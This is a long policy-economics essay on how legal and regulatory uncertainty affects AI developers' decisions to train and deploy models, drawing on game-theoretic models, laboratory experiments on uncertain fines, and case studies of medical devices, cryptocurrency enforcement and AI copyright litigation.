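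Some legal questions about AI have no set date for an answer. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that traditional export controls assume a product moves from one country to another, whereas foreign customers usually reach American models through servers that stay in the United States. How the controls apply to such models remained unsettled after the government relaxed its order on Mythos. Because no decision is in sight, this uncertainty seems to act more like a tax on investment in new models than a reason to delay it.

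### What rivals do to the value of waiting

Even when a decision is coming, the company can lose by waiting if a rival trains a similar model in the meantime. In the original example, waiting is no longer worth it once it costs the company about a quarter of the model's value, or $3 billion.

| Situation | Train now | Wait a year | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision in a year, no rival | $2.2bn | $3.8bn | Wait |
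| Decision in a year, but waiting costs 40 percent of the model's value | $2.2bn | $1.2bn | Train |
| Light or strict restriction, no bar | $2.2bn | $2.0bn | Train |
| Decision in a year, and a barred model is worth $4.5bn for internal use | $4.0bn | $3.8bn | Train |
| No decision ever | $2.2bn | $2.0bn | Train |

The rival faces the same government, however, and may hold back too. Suppose that two companies have identical prospects, and that a company that waits while the other trains loses 40 percent of its model's value. If training first adds no value, each company will wait as long as it expects the other to wait, and both will be better off. But if a head start would add more than about $2.7 billion to a model's value, each company will train regardless of what it expects the other to do. Each then ends up with $2.2 billion, when it could have had $3.8 billion if both had waited.

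A public threat that applies to every company is more likely to cause a delay than a private warning to one, because each company can see that its competitors have the same reason to hold back. A company that is warned privately cannot tell whether its rivals have been warned too.

### A race in which everyone could lose

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models a race between two players to deploy AGI, where an unsafe system would be a disaster for both. The players, which Tan mainly takes to be the United States and China, care only about average outcomes. The first to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower.

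Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it and π the chance that it is safe, which rises with time spent on safety research. S is the share of the benefits that goes to the follower, and D is what each player would lose in a catastrophe. The expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. A player therefore prefers to lead as soon as V is greater than I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π], however bad the catastrophe would be. But the leader expects a net gain only if V is greater than [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ [(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region," because players in it deploy AGI even though they expect a net loss.

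Suppose the winner takes everything, so that S is zero, deployment costs $5 billion, AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player $100 billion. A player will want to lead once AGI is worth $6.25 billion, but leading brings a net gain only above $31.25 billion. If AGI is worth $20 billion, the leader expects to lose $9 billion and the follower $20 billion. Doubling the cost of a catastrophe would raise the threshold for a net gain to $56.25 billion but would not change the threshold for wanting to lead.

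Players who trust their own safety work more than their rival's want even more to go first. If a player thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent, going first reduces its expected loss from a catastrophe by $10 billion. That is twice the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy AGI even if AGI had no commercial value. Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

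Liability changes the result because only the leader has to pay it. In the winner-takes-all case, a liability of P raises the point at which a player wants to lead to

[I + (1 − π)P] ÷ π

If P is twice D, or $200 billion here, a player will wait until AGI is worth $56.25 billion, the lowest value at which the expected benefits cover the expected harm to both players combined. Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that a smaller liability would still narrow the suicide region. Players would have to hand over the money before deployment and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate.

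Tan wants an uncertified leader to lose the money whether or not AGI turns out to be unsafe, but in the equations the leader loses it only if AGI is unsafe. If the loss were certain, $40 billion would have the same effect in the example as $200 billion does in the equations. That makes the idea rather more practical than Tan's figure suggests, though for a real catastrophe the sum could still be impossible to raise.

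Tan also considers sharing the prize. If the follower could count on about 44 percent of the benefits in the example, a player would wait as long as it would under the $200 billion liability.

The bleak result about catastrophe depends heavily on Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the rival deploys right away with a system that is just as likely to be unsafe. If the rival would also hold back, or would use the extra time to make its system safer, waiting would make a catastrophe less likely, and the expected harm would no longer be the same whether the player deployed or waited. Tan contrasts this result with a 2025 RAND study of players who had not yet started racing. In that study, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that both players could stably choose caution if the harm from an unsafe system was greater than the advantage of going first.

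Tan's model is useful to the US government because in it a legal penalty can restrain a company that shared danger does not, but this does not mean that the penalty should be vague. As in Baker and Raskolnikov's model, making a penalty less predictable changes nothing if its average stays the same, and Tan's forfeit depends on a condition that players can check in advance. Uncertainty about the value of AGI does not change any of the thresholds either, and Tan leaves the value of being able to wait as a question for future research. An American penalty would also not restrain a Chinese player, which is a serious limitation if the race is the one that Tan mainly describes.

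### The first months after release

How much an AI company loses by waiting depends on when its models make money. Ball argued in a June 2026 post, quoted by Willison, that developers recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, when the model is still among the best available. Rivals then catch up and profit margins shrink, he wrote, so "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" in which the investment can pay off. Ball had an interest in the matter. mtslive's *6/25* describes him as head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI, which the government had just asked not to release its new GPT-5.6 model to the public.

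If he is right, officials can do a lot of damage without barring any model. Suppose the $12 billion model would earn half its value in its first four months on sale. If a government review delayed its release by two months while rivals caught up, the company would lose $3 billion. If there were also a 40 percent chance of a bar, the delay would reduce the expected profit from training now from $2.2 billion to $0.4 billion.

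But a short sales window also gives companies a reason to start early. A company that begins training a year after its rivals could miss most of the window. It would then lose far more than a quarter of the model's value, the point at which waiting stops being worthwhile. Ball's account therefore supports the view that legal uncertainty makes models less profitable, but it gives less support to the idea that companies will wait, unless they all wait together.

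The window may matter less than Ball thinks. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya flags a payback problem for frontier AI labs* (2026) reported in August that Fable, then Anthropic's most capable model on general sale, brought in only 11 percent of the company's revenue. Most customers were choosing cheaper models. The figure came second-hand from an analyst's chart, and it doesn't measure how many customers come to Anthropic because it has the best model. Still, if the figure is roughly right, the government could keep a top model off the market without costing its developer much revenue in the short run, which would weaken the threat.

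Some developers might welcome a slower pace. Thompson (2026) argued in *Frontier Overhangs* that rapid improvement had created business problems for the leading companies and that slowing down would ease them, although he believed their concern for safety was sincere. His argument fits the case in which both companies gain if both wait, but it does not mean that either would wait alone.

The closest thing to such a joint pause came in August 2026, when the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood to a caution flag in a motor race, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. The theory predicts roughly this behavior from companies that expect a decision soon. But he was describing a few weeks of apparent calm, and outsiders could not see whether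 the companies had also slowed their training.

### Data centers and the world market

Ball also argued that investors are paying for data centers on the assumption that American companies can sell AI almost anywhere in the world, and that nobody would build a $100 billion data center to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access." He wrote this on the day the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted users, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Four days later the government lifted the controls altogether.

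A data center is an even clearer case of irreversible investment than a training run, since it takes longer to build and to pay for itself. Suppose one costs $100 billion and will be worth $130 billion if its owner can serve customers worldwide, but only $80 billion if the government confines it to the home market. If the chance of that restriction is 30 percent, building now has an expected profit of $15 billion. Waiting a year to find out is worth about $19 billion, so the owner waits.

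This would slow AI development more thoroughly than a threat against a single model, because every large training run needs a place to run. It would also hold back hospitals, banks and anyone else who wanted to run existing models. Some of the harm would outlast the uncertainty. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) argued that customers had learned from even a temporary order that it might be unwise to depend on American frontier models for anything essential, and that they needed backups.

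### Insurance and the cost of capital

Companies normally deal with legal risk by insuring against it or spreading it among investors. Both work badly if a single decision can harm everyone at once.

An insurer that covers 100 companies, each with a 10 percent chance of facing a $1 million claim, expects to pay $10 million. If the claims are unrelated, it will hardly ever have to pay more than $19 million, so a reserve of $9 million on top of the expected claims is enough. If one court ruling will decide all the claims together, the insurer still expects to pay $10 million, but it has a 10 percent chance of paying $100 million, so it needs a reserve of $90 million on top of the expected claims. If keeping each dollar in reserve costs the insurer 10 cents a year, the total premium rises from about $11 million to $19 million, although the companies are no more likely to lose in court.

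AI is unusually exposed to this problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80 percent of AI deployments depend on just three model providers, so a single defect could produce claims against thousands of businesses. A ruling on who is liable for such defects could also produce claims on that scale. Most of the risk currently falls under ordinary insurance policies that do not mention AI, and insurers have begun to exclude it. The paper, whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, calls on governments to reduce legal uncertainty. It also warns of a repeat of what followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover and construction projects stalled.

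Difficulty getting liability insurance would probably slow the use of frontier models more than their training. Liability insurance pays people whom a company has harmed, but it does not replace the revenue a developer loses when the government bars a model. If vague liability law made cover expensive or unavailable, businesses that use AI agents would pull back first, and developers would be affected mainly through lower sales.

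Developers' shareholders and lenders bear the risk that the government will bar a new model. Investors will want a higher return for bearing this risk because they can't avoid it by buying shares in several AI companies. A legal theory that lets the government stop one frontier model could let it stop them all, and the companies that supply the chips and data centers would suffer too. By contrast, an investor who owns shares in many drug companies need not worry much about one failed trial, because another company's success may make up for it.

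A higher cost of capital affects some projects more than others. If the revenue from the $12 billion model arrives two years after the company pays for training, raising the discount rate from 10 to 15 percent reduces the expected profit from training now from $2.2 billion to about $1.6 billion. The company would still go ahead if it expected no decision. A $100 billion data center that brings in $20 billion a year for ten years is far more sensitive because so much of its revenue comes later. The same increase in the discount rate reduces its profit from $23 billion to less than half a billion.

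It is harder to say whether such a rise would affect the leading developers. Mowshowitz thought their high valuations let them easily afford the cost of delays. But a commentary in the newsletter A Letter a Day, written ahead of SpaceX's planned stock-market listing, argued that pension funds, endowments and sovereign funds already held about as much in AI companies as their rules allowed, and that the developers would soon have to sell shares to the public. A company in that position would be vulnerable to an unresolved legal threat in the months before it sold shares, but much less so once it had raised the money.

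## Experiments and studies from other industries

In theory, legal uncertainty can make a company more cautious or less, depending on the penalty, the company's rivals and whether a decision is coming. Nobody has tested this experimentally on the boards of AI companies, but researchers have run experiments on students and followed companies in other industries through periods when the law was unclear.

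### Unpredictable fines

In *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law* (2004), Baker, Harel and Kugler tested whether an unpredictable penalty deters people more than a predictable one with the same average. They gave 44 undergraduates at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem 40 shekels each, then worth about $8. In each of 27 rounds, the students chose whether to take another 30 shekels at the risk of "being caught and required to pay a fine." At the end, a computer picked two rounds at random, and the students tossed coins and rolled dice for real money.

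The rounds differed in how much the students knew. In some they knew the exact fine and their chance of paying it, for example a 30 percent chance of paying 50 shekels. In others a coin toss would decide whether the fine was 40 or 60 shekels, or whether the chance of being caught was 20 or 40 percent. In the vaguest rounds the students knew the two possibilities but not how likely each was. The average penalty was the same in each version, and students who took the money would always come out ahead on average.

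When the students knew both the fine and the chance of being caught, they took the money 57 percent of the time. The rate fell to 33 percent when a coin toss would decide each of these, and to 23 percent when the students didn't know the odds for either. Harel had predicted in earlier work that people would prefer an uncertain punishment, so the result was not obvious in advance.

Most of the drop came from the coin tosses. The further drop when the odds were unknown had only marginal statistical significance. A government could therefore get most of this effect by announcing a lottery of fines with publicly known odds.

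The effect also depended on how well it paid to break the rule, as the share of students who took the money shows:

| Average gain from taking the money | Fine and chance known | Coin toss decides both | Odds of both unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 shekels | 84% | 59% | 52% |
| 15 shekels | 55% | 32% | 9% |
| 7.5 shekels | 32% | 9% | 9% |

Uncertainty stopped nearly all the students from taking the money when the average gain was 15 shekels, but about half took it when the average gain was 24 shekels, even though they had the least information. Lang's model predicts the same pattern, which suggests that legal uncertainty may be less effective at deterring development of the most valuable AI models. The evidence for this pattern is thin, though, because each figure is based on only 44 choices, and the most profitable rounds also had the lowest chance of being caught.

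An experiment at the University of California, Santa Barbara, later produced a similar result with 125 participants, who decided whether to speed on an imaginary commute. They earned 60 cents for driving legally and $1, minus any fine, for speeding. In the uncertain rounds, they faced either a one-in-three chance of a 90-cent fine or a two-in-three chance of a 45-cent fine, and did not know which. The expected fine was 30 cents either way, so the uncertainty did not change the average payoff from speeding. Participants sped about 60 percent of the time in these rounds, significantly less often than when they knew which combination applied. The uncertain rounds always came first, so practice might explain some of the difference, although the researchers found almost no trend within each block of ten rounds.

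Participants in the same experiment also sped considerably less when the average fine rose from 30 cents to 50 cents. Officials can openly announce an increase in strictness like this one.

### When the law itself is in doubt

In both experiments, people knew which choice could get them fined and were unsure only about the punishment. A company facing a vague law may also be unsure whether it is breaking it, and that kind of uncertainty seems to affect people differently.

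In *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, Feldman and Teichman (2009) gave several hundred students in Israel and the United States different versions of one hypothetical scenario. The expected punishment was the same in every version. In some versions, punishment was uncertain because the authorities enforced a clear law imperfectly, and in others because the law itself was imprecise. The students were less likely to comply when the law was imprecise.

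In the standard economic model, a company with a 30 percent chance of paying a penalty should behave the same way whether officials catch 30 percent of obvious violations or a court has a 30 percent chance of deciding that the company broke the law. But managers in the first case know that they are breaking the law, while those in the second can tell themselves, their employees and their shareholders that they are probably acting legally. This is a plausible reason for the students' answers, and it would apply at least as well to an AI company whose staff believe in what they are building.

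The students in these surveys had no money at stake. Feldman and Teichman compared two kinds of uncertainty, so their result does not show that a vague law deters less than a clear law with a certain penalty. Together with the experiments on fines, though, it suggests that a clear prohibition with an unpredictable punishment deters most. A government that kept the prohibition vague would lose some of that deterrence.

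*Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms* reports an experiment in which a social norm of noncompliance had a much greater effect than a norm of compliance. If companies behave similarly, one AI developer that openly ignores a vague warning could embolden its rivals more than several cautious developers restrain them.

### From students to companies

The largest fine in the Jerusalem experiment was 70 shekels, the total a student who took the money would have, so nobody could leave owing money. Baker and colleagues warned against applying results from such small stakes to large gambles and called any conclusions tentative.

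A student who turned down the 30 shekels also lost only 30 shekels, because no other student could take them. An AI company that declines to train a model may lose its customers to one that does. No experiment of this kind has included a rival, so none can show whether competition would outweigh the dislike of unknown odds.

*Probabilistic Compliance* presents a theoretical model in which the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. The paper suggests that a regulator can counter this either by clarifying the law or by repeating that it is still ambiguous. The second option gives some support to deliberate uncertainty, but officials would have to issue a new warning whenever companies' lawyers became less cautious.

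Laboratory experiments fine participants automatically when a random draw goes against them. Officials and judges, however, may hesitate to impose an enormous penalty on a company that could not have known where the limit was. If companies expect this hesitation, a larger penalty may do little more to deter them.

### Medical devices without a settled path to approval

Studies of industries avoid some of these problems because they record what companies did with their own money. But legal uncertainty usually coincides with other changes, such as stricter law, falling sales or bad publicity, and researchers have to find a way to separate its effects from theirs.

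Medical devices offer a fairly good comparison. The first device of its kind needs FDA approval before anyone has settled what evidence the agency will want, and later devices can follow its example. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that pioneers spent 34 percent, or 7.2 months, longer in the approval process than the devices that followed them, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs more than 7 percent of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had instead found an advantage for companies that moved first.

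Stern found that approval times had little to do with how new the technology was, and that they fell when the FDA published objective guidelines. So a good part of the delay for pioneers seems to come from companies and officials not knowing what was required, rather than from regulators being justifiably stricter with unfamiliar technology. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports Stern's suggestion that timely guidance documents and better communication would clear up some of the uncertainty.

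A frontier model resembles a pioneer device, since by definition it can do things that officials have not reviewed. But delaying a frontier model would cost much more. A successful heart valve can sell for many years, while a delay of 7.2 months could use up the entire short sales window that Dean Ball described for frontier models.

A penalty for going first could also slow the frontier in a way that a general threat would not, because each developer would rather let a rival submit the first model of a new generation. But a developer that wants to follow quickly still has to train its model while it waits, so the penalty would give it a reason to delay the release but very little reason to delay the training.

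### The implant makers who lost their suppliers

Legal uncertainty can also stop an industry by scaring off its suppliers. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies a case of this in medical implants.

In the 1980s a company called Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint in the United States. Surgeons discovered that the joints were breaking up and patients were losing bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from all of them. It faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Around the same time, patients with silicone breast implants were suing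 the suppliers of silicone.

Suppliers had relied on established legal doctrines under which a company that sells a sound raw material is not normally liable for what the buyer makes with it. They now doubted that these doctrines would protect them enough. DuPont and several other large suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others demanded that customers prove they had enough insurance to cover the supplier's losses.

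To measure the effect on innovation, Galasso and Luo searched the text of 227,866 device patents for words associated with implants and identified the technical categories in which at least 80 percent of patents were for implants. They compared patenting in these categories with patenting of other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants because the scandals might have reduced demand for them. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. It also fell among American companies relative to foreign ones, which could more easily buy polymers from foreign suppliers. This makes it less likely that the decline happened because patients lost faith in implants.

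In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they did not help design or make the implants. Patenting recovered four to five years later but did not surge to make up for the lost years. The implant industry apparently didn't have the rush of investment that Bernanke's theory allows for once uncertainty ends. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from having fewer faulty implants.

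The 36 percent figure combines the effect of legal uncertainty with the effect of predictable legal bills. The law turned out to be lenient, since DuPont kept winning, but even a supplier certain to win every case would have stopped selling five cents' worth of plastic if each lawsuit cost $60,000 to defend. The figure is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that uncertainty alone can do great damage.

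Galasso and Luo's model also combines legal costs, which can include damages, lawyers' fees, lost staff time and the supplier's dislike of unknown odds. Suppose the most that any implant maker would pay for a unit of polymer is $1. A supplier with no legal worries charges 50 cents, and half of the potential implant makers find it worthwhile to develop a product. If each sale also brings the supplier 50 cents in expected legal costs, it raises the price to 75 cents, and only a quarter of them go ahead. If the expected legal costs are more than $1 per sale, whatever their mix, no price makes the sale worthwhile, and the supplier leaves the market.

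A supplier abandons a market this easily only if the market is tiny compared with the rest of its business. By one estimate, selling polymers for implants brought in 0.005 percent as much as selling them to other industries. DuPont's own patenting did not suffer, because it still had all its other customers. The most important suppliers to AI developers depend heavily on sales for AI. Nvidia, for example, sells most of its chips for AI, so it would have far more reason to fight a legal threat than to leave the market. The suppliers most likely to leave are those for whom frontier AI is a small part of their business and a liability risk, such as general insurers or companies that license data. Developers could often replace these suppliers or do without them.

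Greater liability can accompany more innovation. Galasso and Luo describe a study by Viscusi and Moore, which found that large American companies in the 1980s that spent more on liability insurance also spent more on research relative to their size. In their own earlier work, Galasso and Luo found that medical-device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. This is likely because doctors who worry about lawsuits want safer equipment, which gives companies a reason to invent it. An AI developer that knew it would have to pay for harm might similarly spend more on safety research. It is harder to see what a developer would invent in response to a legal threat it could not understand.

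A newer study, Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, separates the sale of products from the research behind them. It combined data on lawsuits with data on new products from leading medical-device companies. After a lawsuit, the company being sued and others selling the same kind of device introduced fewer new products. But patenting didn't slow down, and the drop in new products didn't spread to other kinds of device.

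These companies resemble frontier developers more than DuPont did, because they were defending their own main products. They released less but kept developing, much as critics of the proposal expect AI companies to do. AI developers have even less reason to cut development, because they can use unreleased models internally.

### Investment in buildings and investment in research

*Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (Gulen and Ion, 2016) studied publicly traded American companies across industries between 1987 and 2013. It measured uncertainty with an index that combines newspaper coverage of economic policy, tax provisions about to expire, and disagreement among forecasters. When the index doubled, the average company's quarterly investment rate fell by about 8.7 percent of its usual level. Companies whose investments were hard to reverse cut back more, as the theory of the option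 to wait predicts, and so did those that depended on government spending.

The index rises when people disagree about what the government will do, regardless of whether they expect it to be strict or lenient, so it comes closer to measuring pure uncertainty than the implant study does. But it also tends to rise in recessions, when companies invest less anyway. Canada's economy suffers many of the same shocks, so Gulen and Ion partly corrected for this by using a similar Canadian index to remove the part of American uncertainty that the two countries share. They still found a negative effect on investment.

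An 8.7 percent cut would matter a great deal to a steel company, but for an AI developer whose spending doubles every year, it would delay reaching any given level of spending by about seven weeks. An explicit threat against frontier models would presumably affect AI developers more than a general rise in the index affects the average company. But AI developers, unlike the average company, are racing a few rich competitors for a technology that their founders expect to transform the economy.

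Gulen and Ion measured spending on physical assets such as factories and equipment. Atanassov, Julio and Leng, in *The Bright Side of Political Uncertainty*, found that spending on research and development moves in the opposite direction. They studied elections for state governor, which take place on a fixed schedule regardless of the economy. Companies' research spending relative to their size was 4.6 percent higher in election years. The increase was larger in close elections, in politically sensitive industries and in more competitive industries.

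A company's option to wait until policy is settled can explain both results. A half-built factory is worth little if a new policy makes it unprofitable. A research project costs less to begin, can be useful under several policies, and lets the company expand quickly if the policy turns out to be favorable. Competition strengthens the incentive to do research early, because a company that hasn't done it by the time policy is settled will be behind one that has.

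Frontier AI involves both kinds of spending. Data centers are physical assets, experiments with new training methods are research, and a final training run is somewhere in between. If AI developers respond as other companies have, a vague threat would slow the construction of data centers while encouraging the search for methods that need less computing power. Better methods would offset part of the delay, and officials who track AI progress by counting chips and data centers would not anticipate them.

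An election creates much milder uncertainty than the proposal would. It has a known date, and the new governor may be friendlier to business than the old one. If uncertainty can only turn out badly, companies have less reason to prepare for good news. The 4.6 percent increase is therefore better evidence that research can continue under political uncertainty than that AI research would grow under a threat.

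### Cryptocurrency and regulation by enforcement

The nearest American precedent for the proposal is how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treated cryptocurrency under Gary Gensler, its chair from April 2021 to January 2025. A company that sells shares or other securities to the public generally has to register them and disclose a great deal about itself. An exchange for securities has to register too. Whether a digital token is a security usually depends on a test from the 1946 Supreme Court case *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* Roughly, the test is met if people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others.

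Cryptocurrency companies accused the SEC of "regulation by enforcement." They said it refused to write rules explaining how the old test applied to tokens, and instead sued companies one at a time and left the rest to guess. Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, asked the SEC in July 2022 to write such rules. The SEC sued Coinbase in June 2023 for operating an unregistered exchange, and rejected the request that December. Coinbase complained that the SEC had reviewed its business in 2021 and let it sell shares to the public.

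Gensler defended the SEC by arguing that the law was already clear and the companies disliked it. He said that most tokens were securities and that the companies were free to register. The SEC added that letting a company sell shares did not mean approving its business, and that it had other priorities and could learn more before deciding whether new rules were needed. On this account, the companies were breaking a strict law, and the SEC was not deliberately creating uncertainty.

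Judges gave each side some support. In March 2024 Katherine Polk Failla, a federal judge in New York, let most of the SEC's case against Coinbase go ahead and saw little new in applying the 1946 test to tokens. But in July 2023 two other judges in the same courthouse, one hearing a case against Ripple and the other a case against Terraform, had disagreed about whether the test applies differently to sales to the public through an exchange than to direct sales to large investors. A company that had read both decisions still could not have known which view would apply to its own token.

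In January 2025, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held in *Coinbase v. SEC* that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal to write the rules Coinbase had requested. The court ordered the SEC to give a fuller explanation, but did not order it to write any rules. In a separate opinion, Judge Stephanos Bibas went further and criticized the SEC for suing companies without telling them how to comply. The ruling leaves an agency considerable freedom not to write rules, but the agency has to give reasons that a court can examine. An agency that kept the law unclear to frighten companies would have to admit this or give another reason. The SEC never had to make that choice in Coinbase's case, because under new leadership it dropped its lawsuit against the company in February 2025.

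Critics of the SEC often say that it drove cryptocurrency developers out of the country. Electric Capital, an investment firm that counts these developers from their public code, estimated that the American share of the world's total fell from 38 percent in 2015 to 19 percent in 2024. But Gensler ran the SEC for less than four of those nine years. The share can also fall without anyone leaving. If the United States has 38 of the world's 100 developers and other countries add another 100, the American share drops to 19 percent even though all 38 stayed. India and other countries were adding many new developers. The 2022 crash in cryptocurrency prices also makes it harder to isolate the SEC's effect.

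Even if many developers did leave because of the SEC, we cannot tell from the figures whether they left because the law was unclear or because it was strict. A clear rule requiring nearly every token to be registered would probably have driven many of them abroad too.

AI companies would probably not leave the country as readily as cryptocurrency developers, because frontier models require enormous data centers, which are hard to move and easy for a government to find, while a small team can write cryptocurrency software on laptops almost anywhere. Coinbase is a better comparison. Like the leading AI developers, it was rich, well advised and determined to stay in business, and the threat from the SEC did not make it stop. In 2023 it opened an exchange in Bermuda for customers outside the United States. It also fought the SEC in court and became one of the largest donors to Fairshake, a political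 fund that spent more than $100 million on the 2024 elections. The leading AI companies have far more money than Coinbase did, and they could use it in the same ways while continuing to train new models.

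## Copyright law and European rules as earlier tests on AI companies

AI companies faced unclear law years before the federal actions of 2026. They did not know whether copyright law allowed them to train models on other people's writing, and Meta and Apple said they could not tell what European rules required of their new AI products. No government created this uncertainty to slow AI, but the companies' behavior shows how they respond to a serious legal threat with an uncertain outcome.

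### Whether training on copyrighted works is legal

Companies train large language models on trillions of words, many of them from copyrighted books and articles. Copying these works without permission breaks US copyright law unless it counts as fair use. Judges decide whether it does by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for the work. A use is more likely to qualify if it is "transformative," meaning that it adds something new and serves a different purpose.

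Congress has never said how the fair use test applies to AI. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) contrasts this with the European Union, where a company may copy works for data mining if it has lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out. The US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that AI training does not automatically qualify as fair use and that each case needs its own analysis.

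Judges reached different answers that year. In February Stephanos Bibas, who had just criticized the SEC in the Coinbase case, ruled against a start-up called Ross Intelligence. Ross had trained a legal search engine on headnotes, the short summaries of court opinions in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Bibas decided that this was not fair use because Ross wanted to build a competing product. Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025) called the decision the first US ruling on fair use in an AI case. In 2023 Bibas had left most of the same question to a jury, so a company following the case could not rely on his earlier view.

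In June two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other. William Alsup held that Anthropic made fair use of books when it trained its Claude models on them, but broke the law by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library." Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence. He added that training without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that both decisions depended on the facts of the case. A developer reading these rulings would have learned that the legality of training might depend on where it got the works, what it was selling, and how well the copyright owners' lawyers argued.

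The law was still unsettled in late 2026. In September the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision against Ross, in the first appeals court ruling on AI training. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court specified that the case did not involve generative AI, but lawyers expected others to test its reasoning in the pending suits almost immediately. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argued that the court should not have treated the headnotes as copyrightable.

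The most closely watched of those suits began in December 2023, when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI. Other newspapers, the publisher Ziff Davis, and a group of authors have joined the suit or brought related claims. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the judge, Sidney Stein, had not yet ruled on fair use at the start of November 2026. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It thought training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

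### What the companies stood to lose

A copyright owner who registered a work in time can ask for between $750 and $30,000 for each work a company infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The news publishers suing OpenAI say it infringed 10.8 million works.

| Case | Works | Total at $750 each | Total at $150,000 each | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors against Anthropic | 482,000 | $362 million | $72 billion | $1.5 billion settlement |
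| News publishers against OpenAI | 10.8 million | $8.1 billion | $1.6 trillion | Undecided |

The publishers are unlikely to get near the top figure, since a judge may find that many of the works do not qualify. But OpenAI could not rule out an award larger than the company was worth.

Anthropic settled in September 2025, three months before a trial on how much it owed for piracy. It agreed to pay about $3,000 per book, four times the legal minimum. The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reported that the damages could have run into the hundreds of billions of dollars, though a total that high would have required counting far more of the 7 million pirated copies than the settlement covers. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval in July 2026 and rejected complaints that the settlement was too small. By then, authors and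 publishers had claimed payment for about 91 percent of the books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Some other authors and publishers had opted out and were still suing.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle piracy claims, in the largest known copyright settlement in US history. Judge Alsup had already ruled that the training itself was lawful, so developers can learn little from the settlement about what they would owe if training turned out to be illegal.

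### Why developers kept training larger models

None of this stopped the leading developers. Authors sued Meta in July 2023. A year later Meta released Llama 3.1 and said that training the largest version took almost 50 times as much computation as training the largest Llama 2 model. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the *Times* was suing it. The week Anthropic's settlement became public, the company announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The settlement came to less than 1 percent of that valuation.

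Nobody knows how much the companies would have trained without the lawsuits, but a fifty-fold increase in a year makes it unlikely that the suits held Meta back.

The most obvious explanation is that the companies expected to gain far more than they would lose. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. If its board had put the chance of a $100 billion award at 10 percent, the expected loss would have been $10 billion, or 2 percent of that valuation. A board that thought mainly about the worst case would still have stopped, because an award of $1.6 trillion, more than three times the valuation, would have bankrupted the company. Either the boards do not share the dislike of unknown odds that Ellsberg described, or they did not believe that any judge would impose such a sum.

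They had some reason not to believe it. Nearly all the leading developers had trained on similar material, so a ruling against one would have threatened them all, and a government that wanted a strong AI industry was unlikely to let that happen. In September 2026 the Justice Department asked Stein to hold that training language models on copyrighted works is fair use (Sag, 2026, *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*), and said that mandatory paid licensing would "put U.S. AI companies at a competitive disadvantage" (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). If one company alone had stopped training, it would have fallen behind its rivals without making the industry any safer from a bad ruling.

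The courts were also slow. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020 and did not win in the appeals court until 2026. A board gives less weight to a penalty that is six years away, and a frontier model may earn much of its money in a few months.

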